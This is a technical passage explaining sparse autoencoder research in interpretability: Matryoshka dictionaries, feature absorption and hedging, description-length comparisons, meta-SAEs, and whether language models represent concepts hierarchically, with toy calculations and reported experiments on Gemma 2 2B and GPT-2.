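Nesting takes less training time than training a separate SAE at each size, but it adds training time for someone who wants only one large dictionary. If training time is proportional to width, training Bussmann and colleagues' five sizes separately would take about 1.9 times as long as training the largest alone, compared with 1.5 times for one nested dictionary. For Peter and Søgaard's three sizes, the figures are 1.75 and 1.25.

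### Better reconstruction brings absorption back

Bussmann and colleagues trained variants with more or less nesting, which differed in both downstream performance and absorption. With the standard five prefixes, weighting the errors by block size gives the shortest prefix about 3% of the total weight and the full dictionary 53%, instead of 20% each.

| Change to the standard design | Downstream performance | Absorption |
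|---|---|---|
| Errors weighted by block size | better, similar to BatchTopK | worse |
| Three prefixes instead of five | better | worse |
| Ten prefixes instead of five | much worse | slightly better |
| Gradients stopped between blocks | worse | better at low L0 |

In every case, the change that improved reconstruction increased absorption, and the change that reduced absorption harmed reconstruction.

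Bussmann and colleagues kept equal weights because the gap in downstream loss closed anyway with more training, higher L0 and larger dictionaries. After the 200 million training tokens of these tests, the standard design was still behind BatchTopK, so its good downstream results depend on a generous training budget. (Researchers have also tuned these weights to cancel hedging in the early latents.)

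### Why error against L0 is an unfair comparison

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. Absorption improves an SAE's position on this plot because it lowers L0, from 0.5 to 0.4 in the worked example, without adding error.

Suppose the faithful and absorbing dictionaries must both have an L0 of 0.4. The faithful one can reach this by never firing its child latent, which leaves an average squared error of 0.1. The inputs have a variance of 0.33, so it explains only about 70% of the variance, while the absorbing dictionary explains 100%. The match with the Gemma figure is a coincidence. The absorbing dictionary therefore ranks far higher on the plot, even though its parent latent has a hole and the faithful dictionary's latents are correct.

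Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, derived a general version of this result. They assumed that concepts are at right angles to each other and equally strong, and that each latent stands for either one concept or a sum of several. If every latent stands for a single concept, then

error + L0 = average number of concepts present

In the worked example, the average number of concepts is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The faithful dictionary can have an L0 of 0.5 and no error, or an L0 of 0.4 and an error of 0.1, so L0 plus error is 0.5 either way. The absorbing dictionary has a sum of 0.4, which is lower than any dictionary of single-concept latents can reach. Mencattini and colleagues proved that if the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, any unmixed SAE that reconstructs at least as well must have a higher L0. They also trained small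 TopK SAEs on 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, with a penalty on mixed latents. Purer latents came with higher error or higher L0, as the theory predicts.

Any method that removes absorption should therefore look somewhat worse on the usual plot. But other causes may account for part of the two-point gap on Gemma. One is dead latents, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's per-prefix auxiliary loss reduced but did not eliminate on synthetic data. Another is the compromise between the short prefixes and the full dictionary, which can add error even where there is no absorption to prevent. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

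### Description length as an alternative

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed comparing SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to send an activation vector to someone who already has the decoder. The sender has to say which latents fire and how strongly. For a dictionary of N latents, with B bits for each activation, this takes at most about

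L0 × (B + log₂ N)

bits per token. An open SAE for GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per activation needs 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision takes 5,376. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible 128-token text would have an L0 of 1, but just naming the right latent would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 for this case, apparently because it multiplies the two terms instead of adding them.) Description length thus penalizes very wide dictionaries, which L0 alone does not.

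Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with the same reconstruction error but different widths and L0. The widest and sparsest SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits, and the narrowest and densest learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could be part of several digits.

The simple formula does not help with absorption, because at equal width it still favors the dictionary with the lower L0. A more exact count uses how often each latent fires, since rare events take more bits to report than common ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of "animal" and "bird". If the sender reports on "bird" only when "animal" is active, these two latents together take fewer bits than separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", even though L0 is higher.

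The same count for the worked example, covering only which latents fire, gives the following.

| Dictionary | What the sender reports | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | both latents, separately | 1.44 |
| Absorbing | both latents, separately | 1.35 |
| Faithful | the child only if the parent fires | 1.30 |
| Absorbing | the second latent only if the first is silent | 1.30 |

When each latent is encoded separately, the absorbing dictionary still has the shorter code. The faithful dictionary's code is shorter only if it can use the hierarchy and the absorbing dictionary's code cannot use the fact that its two latents never fire together. If both codes can use these facts, they are equally long, because both dictionaries distinguish the same three inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues have a reason to allow only the use of the hierarchy, because they want people to be able to understand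 latents separately or in small trees. The preference for the faithful dictionary therefore comes from that requirement, not from the bit count.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs by description length, although Nabeshima suggested it as a promising direction in 2024. As a rough comparison, Nabeshima's formula gives 648 bits for a nested dictionary of 25,000 latents and 609 bits for an ordinary dictionary of 10,000 that reconstructs about as well, assuming an L0 of 30 and 7 bits per activation. The nested dictionary's description is about 6% longer. A code that used parent-child pairs might close the gap, depending on how many of the active latents form such pairs, which would have to be measured.

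### When two points matter

The lost accuracy matters most when the reconstruction replaces part of the language model. Bussmann and colleagues warn that the trade-off may be a problem for applications that need precise reconstruction. For example, if researchers swap an SAE's output into the model and trace how its latents affect the answer, the trace leaves out anything the SAE misses. Transcoders raise the same issue. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, a transcoder takes the input of one of the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and learns to approximate the block's output, so that researchers can trace connections between latents more easily. Any error in the approximation is an error in the computation they are trying to follow.

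For these uses, downstream loss is a better guide than variance explained. The risk is greatest at low L0, with a short prefix, or after little training. Raising L0 or width can recover some accuracy, but a higher L0 leaves more latents to interpret on every token. Even an ordinary SAE misses 28% of the variance at an L0 of 40.

The loss in reconstruction accuracy matters much less when a researcher uses individual latents, for example to detect a concept in a text or to steer the model by adding one latent's direction to its activations, because neither use needs the full reconstruction. For these uses, a general latent that fails to fire on some examples of its concept is a bigger problem than a two-point drop in explained variance.

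## Why do the earliest latents come out distorted?

Nesting recovered the toy tree of 20 features almost exactly, but the small remaining errors followed a pattern. Each parent latent's decoder direction contained a little of its children, and child latents contained small negative amounts of their siblings. An early version of *Feature Hedging* describes the same pattern in a Matryoshka SAE with prefixes of 3, 12 and 20 latents. The prefix boundaries matched the tree exactly, separating the three parents, their nine children and eight unrelated features. All three parent latents still included parts of their children, so badly placed boundaries were not the cause. Computing the loss on every possible prefix did not remove the mixing either.

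### The best single latent

The worked example, in which p occurs alone with probability 0.3 and together with c with probability 0.1, shows where the mixing comes from. Suppose the SAE has one latent, whose direction has length one and leans away from p towards c by an angle θ. For any decoder direction, the activation with the smallest error is the projection of the input onto that direction, so the best encoder points the same way as the decoder. The squared error is then sin²θ on p and 1 − sin 2θ on p + c, and the expected error is

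0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

| Direction of the latent | Error on p | Error on p + c | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 17° towards c | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |
| 45°, halfway between p and c | 0.50 | 0 | 0.150 |

The lean makes the reconstruction slightly wrong whenever the parent p occurs alone, but it more than halves the error when the child c is also present. This lowers the loss because squared error penalizes one large error more than several small ones. If the parent occurs alone with probability q and with the child with probability r, the lean angle θ that minimizes the loss satisfies tan 2θ = 2r/q. The lean disappears only if the child never occurs. It grows to 40° if the parent occurs with its child three times as often as without it.

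In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso calculated the loss for both sets of odds. Each time, the loss was lowest when the latent pointed between the parent and child directions. Adding a sparsity penalty did not change this minimum, because the latent already fires whenever the child is present. They also trained a one-latent SAE on inputs where the parent occurred a quarter of the time and the child occurred in a fifth of those cases. The child's share of the latent was about a quarter of the parent's, close to the 0.24 that the formula gives.

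This distortion undermines part of the case for nesting, which assumes that a short prefix learns the parent cleanly. *Broken Latents*, an online post, tested that assumption using an SAE with one latent on toy data containing a parent feature, two child features and an unrelated feature. The latent mixed both children into the parent and left out the unrelated feature.

A latent in a Matryoshka SAE leans less than one in a separate small SAE, because it also has to work in the full dictionary. With two latents, a prefix of one, and both errors weighted equally, the best lean is about 9°. The first latent then reconstructs p with a small error, and the two together reconstruct p + c exactly. The nested loss is 0.084, compared with 0.100 for the faithful dictionary, which has one clean latent per feature. So the faithful dictionary does not minimize the nested loss, even without a sparsity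 penalty.

### Correlation is enough

Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. Suppose feature A has a latent that switches on whenever A is present, and feature B has no latent. The SAE's best reconstruction of B is then B's average amount, given whether A is present. The decoder's constant vector d supplies the average for inputs without A. When A is present, its latent adds the difference, which is the probability of B when A is present minus the probability of B when A is absent.

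Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained one-latent SAEs on four such cases. In each of them, A occurred on a quarter of the inputs.

| Relationship | B when A is present | B when A is absent | Expected amount of B in A's latent | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | no B |
| B is a child of A | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | some B |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | some B, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
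| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a negative amount of B |

In the independent case, the constant vector absorbed the whole effect. It contained B with a strength of 0.2, which is the probability of B, although the data had no constant part. The constant vector acts like a latent that is always on, so every feature without its own latent is in effect its child.

A sparsity penalty helps only with positive correlation. If A's encoder includes some B, the latent also fires when B occurs alone, and a high enough penalty prevents this. An L1 coefficient of 0.1 removed the mixing, but 0.001 did not. The penalty does not help with hierarchy, because a child never occurs without its parent, or with negative correlation, because a negative amount of B does not make the latent fire more often.

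When the SAE had two latents, it recovered A and B perfectly in both the positively correlated and the anti-correlated case, even with the low penalty. The mixing therefore comes from having too few latents. SAEs trained on language models normally have too few, and a short prefix has even fewer.

### How hedging differs from absorption

Both errors involve related features, but they distort the parent latent in opposite ways.

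| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty or budget | squared reconstruction error |
| Which features have latents | both | only one |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | worse | better |
| Relationship required | hierarchy, or close to it | any correlation |
| Parent's encoder in the worked example | p − c | 0.96p + 0.29c |
| Parent's decoder in the worked example | p | 0.96p + 0.29c |
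| Parent's activation on p + c | 0 | 1.25 |

The absorbing latent stops firing when the child feature appears. The hedging latent fires more strongly, at 1.25 instead of 0.96, so a reader who looks only at where it fires will see nothing wrong.

Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, which suggests tying them so that both use the same directions. In the toy experiments of *Broken Latents*, tied SAEs learned every feature correctly when they had at least as many latents as there were features, even with a parent and two children in the data. But tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed problems that looked like absorption. Further toy experiments suggested that this happened because tied SAEs also mix related features together when they have fewer latents than features. Hedging distorts the encoder and decoder alike, so tying them does not prevent it.

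### Measuring hedging in a language model

Hedging is hard to observe directly in a language model. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured it by watching what happens when an SAE gets more room. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent, then giving that feature a latent should pull the part back out. Their measure, the hedging degree, takes four steps:

1. Train an SAE, copy it and add 64 new latents to the copy.
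2. Train both versions further on the same text, so that any systematic difference between them comes from the new latents.
3. For each old latent, take the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions, and measure how much of that difference lies in the space that the new latents span.
4. Subtract the amount that would lie in the space of 64 random directions, and average over all the old latents.

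A value of zero means the old latents moved towards or away from the new ones no more than chance predicts. Correcting for chance matters because Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so 64 random directions capture about a sixth of any vector's length. The measure uses the decoder because absorption changes a parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

Among SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree fell steeply with width. It was especially high in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and still above zero at 65,536. L0 and the choice of layer had much smaller effects. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, possibly because the L1 penalty removes some of the mixing between positively correlated features.

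These figures are useful for comparing widths, but they do not measure the total amount of hedging. The measure captures only features that the 64 new latents pick up, and it rises with the number of latents added until about 250. It also requires training every SAE further, which takes a lot of compute.

In a case study of this mixing, the three researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, which came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this new direction fired on "rel", the HTML attribute that specifies the kind of resource a page links to. Style sheets are one such kind, so the old latent had apparently been a parent with some of its child's direction mixed in.

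An earlier experiment grew a single SAE from 64 latents to 512. About 40 to 50% of the change in the old latents lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for random directions, and the share fell as the SAE grew.

The shortest prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' standard Gemma dictionary has 2,048 latents, within the range where separately trained SAEs hedge heavily. The larger prefixes should reduce this hedging, as they did in the worked example, but the published measurements are of ordinary SAEs, not prefixes.

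Choosing L0 well reduces the mixing but does not eliminate it. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that, in a toy model with more features than latents, mixing was lowest near the correct L0 of 7.6 and much worse at higher and lower values. Even at the correct L0, the latents contained parts of features that had no latents of their own.

The usual reconstruction scores don't reveal this distortion. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features in their synthetic benchmark more strongly correlated, SAEs explained more of the variance but did slightly worse at detecting the true features.

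### Which parents suffer most

How far a parent latent leans toward its children depends on how the parent's occurrences divide among them. Many parents never occur without a child. For example, every word that starts with S is a particular word, and every mention of a weekday is of a particular day. If such a parent has n equally common children that never occur together, the best single direction for the latent is the parent's direction plus 1/n of each child's direction. This is about 21° away from the parent's direction for seven weekdays, 6° for a hundred children and less than 2° for a thousand.

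First-letter features have thousands of children, most of them rare, so they should show hardly any hedging. This makes the first-letter test an easy case for hedging as well as for absorption. *Broken Latents* similarly argues that hedging should be milder when the parent occurs alone much more often than with any given child, but adds that nobody knows how common this is in language models.

### Changing the reconstruction error

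Since squared error causes hedging, one possible fix is to change the error. The early version of *Feature Hedging* proposed snap loss, which trains with squared error first and then switches to the unsquared distance between the input and its reconstruction. In the worked example, the unsquared error is 0.1 for a latent that points along p and rises if the latent leans at all towards c. Training starts with squared error because the unsquared error can have a second minimum at p + c, and the first stage brings the latent close to the correct minimum at p.

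Snap loss recovered the features in small toy examples and removed nearly all the mixing from the Matryoshka SAE on the 20-feature tree. It failed when the correlations were stronger. It also failed when a parent occurred only if at least one of its 14 children did. Weekdays and first letters are parents of this kind. On Gemma 2 2B, with five training runs per design, snap loss made no visible difference to reconstruction or to any SAEBench score compared. The proposed explanation is that hedging in real SAEs is either too large for snap loss to fix or too small to notice.

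### Balancing the two errors

Absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder, and hedging adds some. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore tried to set one against the other. Their balance Matryoshka SAE gives each prefix m its own weight βₘ:

(Σ βₘ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over m in M) + αA

If every weight is one, this is the standard Matryoshka loss. If only the full dictionary has a weight above zero, it is the loss of an ordinary SAE. (With an L1 penalty, each prefix has its own penalty, and βₘ multiplies that too.)

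Two simplified calculations on the worked example show why an intermediate weight can help. Both give the one-latent prefix weight β and the full dictionary weight 1. The lean is calculated with no sparsity penalty. The shortfall is how far the parent's activation on p + c falls below 1. It is calculated with an L1 penalty of 0.2 on the full dictionary and the parent's decoder direction fixed at p.

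| Weight β of the short prefix | Lean of the parent latent | Shortfall on p + c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1, complete absorption |
| 0.25 | 4° | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 6° | 0.2 |
| 1 | 9° | 0.1 |
| very large | 17° | close to 0 |

Lowering the weight reduces hedging and increases absorption, so at some intermediate weight the two roughly cancel in the parent's encoder, which then contains about the right amount of the child. They don't cancel in the parent's decoder, because absorption does not change it. A lower weight can reduce the decoder's lean toward the child, but nothing offsets what remains.

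The toy test used a parent feature that occurred 25% of the time and three child features, each present in 15% of the parent's cases. The prefix held one latent. The parent latent showed absorption when β was zero and hedging when β was very large, and the SAE was nearly perfect when β was 0.25. Training started from the correct solution, so the test shows how each loss shifts a good dictionary, but not whether training would find one.

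They trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 32,768 latents, an L0 of 40 and prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The full dictionary had weight one, and each shorter prefix had a fixed fraction, called the multiplier, of the next longer prefix's weight. They trained ten runs for each multiplier value. A multiplier of 0.75 gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from the shortest prefix to the longest.

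A multiplier near 0.75 gave better results than either a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing, and its absorption score was still good. The researchers could not explain why SCR was best at higher multipliers, since SCR and TPP are supposed to measure much the same thing. Both tests later failed Chanin's reliability checks, so splitting and sparse probing provide the better evidence. The probing included new tasks on parts of speech, such as prepositions, determiners and plural nouns. These concepts are parents of many others, so they belong in the shortest prefixes, where both kinds of distortion should be worst. With ten runs per setting, the results are also less likely to be due to chance than those in most comparisons of SAE variants.

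A multiplier of 0.75 gives the shortest prefix about 10% of the total weight. Bussmann and colleagues weighted by block size instead, which cut that share to about 3% and made absorption worse. Reducing the shortest prefix's weight seems to help only when the reduction is mild, though the two experiments also used different prefix sizes.

### Why one weight cannot suit every child

In the worked example, the shortfall from absorption is 0.2/(2β) whatever the child's frequency, because a rarer child reduces the loss that absorption adds and the loss it removes by the same factor. The lean from hedging is given by tan 2θ = 2βr/(q(1 + β)), so it grows as the child becomes more common relative to the parent alone. A weight that balances the two errors for a common child is therefore too low for a rare one, which is partly absorbed.

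Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso changed the toy model so that the three children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases. The best single weight, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging towards the most common one, but this was still much better than full hedging or full absorption. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but the formula implies that even separate weights would be a compromise for a parent whose children differ in frequency.

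### Stopping the gradients

When Bussmann and colleagues stopped the gradients between blocks, later errors could no longer change the latents of the first prefix, so those latents trained as if β were infinitely large. The first latent in the worked example would then minimize only its own error and tilt the full 17°. Later latents would also no longer push it towards absorption, which fits the variant's lower absorption at low L0. The variant's sparse-probing scores fell, which extra hedging would explain, though the experiment did not measure hedging. Blocking the gradients also prevents the early latents from adapting to the later ones, which alone could explain the worse downstream loss. Bussmann and colleagues dropped the variant but thought that better tests might still reveal benefits.

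### What should a parent latent represent?

All of this assumes that the right parent latent points exactly along p, which one participant questioned in an online discussion of the toy results. Suppose a parent has two children, each present in 40% of the parent's cases and never together. The inputs form three clusters, at p, p + c₁ and p + c₂, all pointing in fairly similar directions. A latent that means "one of these three clusters" seems reasonable to learn, and its direction would include some of c₁ and c₂.

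The best single latent for these inputs points along p + 0.42c₁ + 0.42c₂, and their average is p + 0.4c₁ + 0.4c₂. A hedging parent latent is thus close to the average of all inputs that contain the parent concept. It also fires on exactly those inputs, as long as the children never occur without the parent.

Another participant answered that an SAE should at least find the true features in toy data, where they are known. If it fails on simple examples whose features don't overlap, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the same position in their benchmark, where they treat clean recovery by a dictionary with too few latents as the goal for new designs.

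The distortion matters more for steering than for detection. In a strict hierarchy, a parent latent that leans towards its children does little harm to detection, although its activation varies with which child is present. With looser correlations, it can also fire on a related feature that occurs without the parent. In the two-child example, steering with the latent's direction adds 0.42 units of each child for every unit of the parent, so an attempt to make a model talk about the general concept also pushes it towards two specific ones that can never occur together.

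## Can the latents of a trained dictionary be broken into simpler parts?

A parent latent that leans towards its children carries pieces of several features in one decoder direction, and so does a merged latent such as "red triangle". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for the pieces by training a second, smaller SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder of the first. The meta-SAE receives no text and no activations from the language model. Its inputs are the decoder directions dⱼ, and it learns to approximate each of them with a few directions mₖ, one per meta-latent:

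dⱼ ≈ b + Σ aⱼₖ mₖ, summed over the meta-latents k

The coefficient aⱼₖ is the amount of meta-latent k in latent j, and it is zero for all but a few k. The vector b is constant.

In the earlier example of nine merged latents for three colours and three shapes, each decoder direction is a colour direction plus a shape direction, so six meta-latents can rebuild all nine exactly, with two active for each. Six meta-latents could not do this if the nine directions had nothing in common.

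### What the Einstein latent contains

Leask and colleagues used an SAE with 49,152 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about one for every 21 latents, and used BatchTopK to keep an average of four active per direction. Because 49,152 vectors is a very small training set, they trained on it for 2,000 epochs.

The latent for Albert Einstein split into six meta-latents: science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Their activations ranged from 0.31 for science to 0.19 for the capital E. If the six directions have length one and are at right angles, they account for only about 37% of the squared length of the Einstein direction. The rest could be specific to Einstein or could come from concepts too rare to get a meta-latent. None of the six is about relativity, for example.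 Other latents split less neatly. The one for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the dictionary's decoder directions. To test whether the parts made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's description out of five. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. This is a lenient test, because the four wrong answers described random latents, and GPT-4o-mini had written each meta-latent's description by looking at the latents that contain it.

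The team also tried editing the meta-latents. The SAE has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris, and swapping them made GPT-2 place Tokyo in France and Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. Removing three of Tokyo's meta-latents and adding one from Paris that represents features of Romance languages changed the language and currency but kept Tokyo in Japan and Asia. A meta-latent for words containing "us" could also make GPT-2 place Tokyo in France, though it makes little sense as a part of Paris. The team found these edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, so some may have worked by chance.

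### Which latents of a larger dictionary are new

Many meta-latents closely matched latents that an ordinary SAE of about the meta-SAE's size had learned from GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed almost as well as before. A large dictionary therefore seems to consist partly of combinations of latents that a small one already has.

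Stitching shows how large that part is. Bussmann and Leask (2024), in *stitching saes of different sizes*, took one latent at a time from a larger SAE and added it to a smaller one. If the latent supplies something the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction error falls. If it repeats something, the stitched SAE counts the same information twice, and the error usually rises. Since trying every combination would take too much compute, they sorted latents by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions and the nearest direction in the smaller SAE. They counted a latent as new if this was 0.7 or less, and otherwise as a version of an old one. These are the results for adding latents from a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent one:

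| Similarity to the nearest old latent | Latents | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("new") | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| above 0.7 ("old") | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Together, the 657 new latents reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and its similarity to the closest latents in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3.

For this pair, 43% of the latents were new. Bussmann and Leask put the share at about 35% overall, the source of the figure "about a third". The share depends on the threshold, which they chose somewhat arbitrarily, and Leask and colleagues later used 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs. In the direct test, 281 of the "old" latents also reduced the error, so 59% of the larger SAE's latents helped when added alone. Random differences between training runs probably explain little of this, because 94% of the latents had a match when Leask and colleagues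 compared SAEs of the same size.

Leask and colleagues also swapped groups of similar latents between the two SAEs. Most swaps raised the error a little, and almost all lowered L0. Some of the larger SAE's latents resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square".

### Is there a true set of units?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units can be broken down further). In their conjecture about unlimited dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues in effect hoped that SAEs approach such a set. The stitching results show that small dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-SAE results suggest that large ones are not atomic. Leask and colleagues therefore conclude that no single width is right and that researchers should choose a width to suit the task. They leave open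 whether canonical units exist at all. Their evidence comes from two language models and does not include very large SAEs.

Neither experiment tested uniqueness in depth. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On Pythia-160M, latents from different SAEs matched less well when the dictionaries were wider or L0 was higher, and better after longer training.

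Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more hopeful in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if a model's activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, and L0 is set correctly, then wider SAEs recover more of these features, starting with the most common. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that embed whole texts. About 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match (similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. This is compatible with the stitching results, because a larger dictionary can keep most of the old latents and still use many of its extra latents for variants of them.

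Peng and colleagues also ran the decomposition in reverse, writing the latents of a small SAE as sums of latents from the largest one. A latent for "transform" in the 4,096-latent SAE mixed the word itself, the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers, sequences of mathematical transformations and the general idea of change. The largest SAE had a separate latent for each. Since the large dictionary can supply parts for the small one, just as the small one did for the large one on GPT-2, a successful decomposition does not show which dictionary is simpler.

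Their best evidence for the larger one is that related latents stopped sharing a direction. Among latents for words that begin with "a" and particular second letters, the median similarity fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. But L0 also doubled between these two SAEs, from 64 to 128, and Peng and colleagues suspect that splitting happens mainly because L0 is too low. Embeddings of whole texts may also behave differently from the single-token activations that most SAEs are trained on.

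### Comparing nested and ordinary dictionaries

A meta-SAE can also measure how much the latents of a dictionary have in common. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on the decoders of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as the SAE it was trained on, with an average of four active for each decoder direction. At the largest SAE width, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK decoder directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones. The explained variance grew with width for BatchTopK SAEs but stayed about level for Matryoshka SAEs.

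A meta-SAE can explain some of that variance even if the directions share no content. One of this size could copy a quarter of the directions, ignore the rest and still explain about 25%, assuming the directions average out to roughly zero. Shared content accounts for the variance explained above that floor, which is 30 points for the BatchTopK dictionary and 17 for the Matryoshka dictionary. The floor for Leask and colleagues' much smaller meta-SAE is about 5%, so its 55% is not comparable with the BatchTopK dictionary's 55% here.

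A simpler score is each latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the same decoder, averaged over all latents. Bussmann and colleagues found substantially lower scores for Matryoshka SAEs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) trained their own SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for *OrtSAE*, and their figures imply that the score is about 1.8 times as high for BatchTopK SAEs as for Matryoshka ones.

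Absorption raises the score, although Bussmann and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and *C²R* (2026) treat a high score as a sign of composition. In the worked example, the two decoder directions have a similarity of 0 in the faithful dictionary and 0.71 in the absorbing one. Matryoshka SAEs might therefore score lower only because they absorb less.

The limited size of a prefix is a separate reason to expect less composition. Suppose a prefix has room for six latents and the data consist of the nine coloured shapes. Six separate latents for colours and shapes reconstruct all nine, while six merged latents reconstruct only six exactly, so the separate latents have the lower loss. This holds only if the sparsity budget allows two active latents per input. With a budget of one, the merged latents have the lower nested loss.

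### What a shared direction means

A dictionary can have low similarity between its directions and still be useless. If 65,536 directions were drawn at random in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the average similarity to the nearest neighbour would be only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues came close to this random level by adding a penalty on similar decoder directions. Their similarity score was 2.7 times lower than BatchTopK's, but at an L0 of 70 their composition rate, measured with meta-SAEs, was only 15% lower than that of ordinary SAEs. Absorption fell by 65%.

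High similarity does not make a dictionary bad, either. Halfway between the faithful and absorbing dictionaries, the child latent has the direction c + 0.5p, and the parent latent fires at 0.5 instead of 1 when the child is present. Both latents still fire on exactly the right inputs, but their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.45. Peng and colleagues use the same algebra to argue that when a child never occurs without its parent, the data do not determine how much of the parent belongs in the child's direction.

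The Einstein latent has two possible explanations. GPT-2 may represent "scientist", "German" and "famous" as separate features that are all present whenever Einstein is mentioned, in which case the SAE has merged them. Or GPT-2 may have a single Einstein feature whose direction lies near the directions for other scientists because the model uses them in similar ways. A meta-SAE cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only decoder directions, which could be the same in both.

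To push latents apart during training, Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 Large alongside its own meta-SAE and penalized decoder directions that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. With a moderate penalty, the average correlation between latents' firing fell by 7.5% and an automated interpretability score rose by 7.6%, while reconstruction error increased by 9.3%. A latent for "too" split into one for "too hot" and one for "me too". The strongest penalty increased the error by 13 to 20% and made the firing of different latents more correlated. Levinson attributes this to the penalty also separating directions that are close for good reason, and accepts that a single Einstein latent may be worth a place in the dictionary.

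### Meta-latents and early Matryoshka latents

Both a meta-SAE and the first block of a Matryoshka SAE give a short list of broad concepts that a larger set of latents refines. Nobody appears to have checked whether the two lists are the same. The indirect evidence is that meta-latents partly resemble the latents of small SAEs, and the first block is itself a kind of small SAE. Leask, Bussmann and their co-workers linked latents of the 49,152-latent SAE that shared a meta-latent, and separately linked those that lay close to the same latent of a 3,072-latent SAE. Both methods produced the same number of links, but only about 29% of the links matched.

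A mismatch is also to be expected because the training data differ. A meta-SAE weights every decoder direction equally, however rarely its latent fires, whereas a Matryoshka prefix is trained on tokens, so common concepts count for more. A concept shared by a hundred rare latents, such as the names of chemical elements, could have its own meta-latent but still be too infrequent to appear in the first block.

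An early Matryoshka latent has an encoder that takes the language model's activations as input, so a researcher can see directly where it fires. A meta-latent has no such encoder, so a researcher can find it in a text only through the latents that contain it. For example, to detect words that start with S using an ordinary dictionary, a researcher would have to combine the S latent with the "short" latent and every other latent whose direction contains the S meta-latent.

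## Are a language model's concepts organised as a hierarchy?

The worked example built a hierarchy into the data. Whenever the child feature was present, the activation vector was the parent's direction p plus a perpendicular direction c. Matryoshka SAEs are useful to the extent that language models represent concepts in roughly this way. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that they do, at least at the last step, where the model chooses its next token.

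### A parent plus a refinement

A language model has one output vector for every token in its vocabulary. At the last layer, it takes the dot product of its activation vector with each output vector, and a larger dot product makes the corresponding token more probable. Adding a vector v to the activation therefore changes the log odds between two tokens by v · (g₁ − g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are their output vectors.

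Park and colleagues define the vector for a concept such as "animal" by the effect of adding it. The vector must make animal words more probable without changing the relative odds of different animals, or of the values of an unrelated concept, such as English and French. If it made "dog" more likely relative to "cat", it would be a mixture of "animal" and "dog". So the vector must have the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with every other word.

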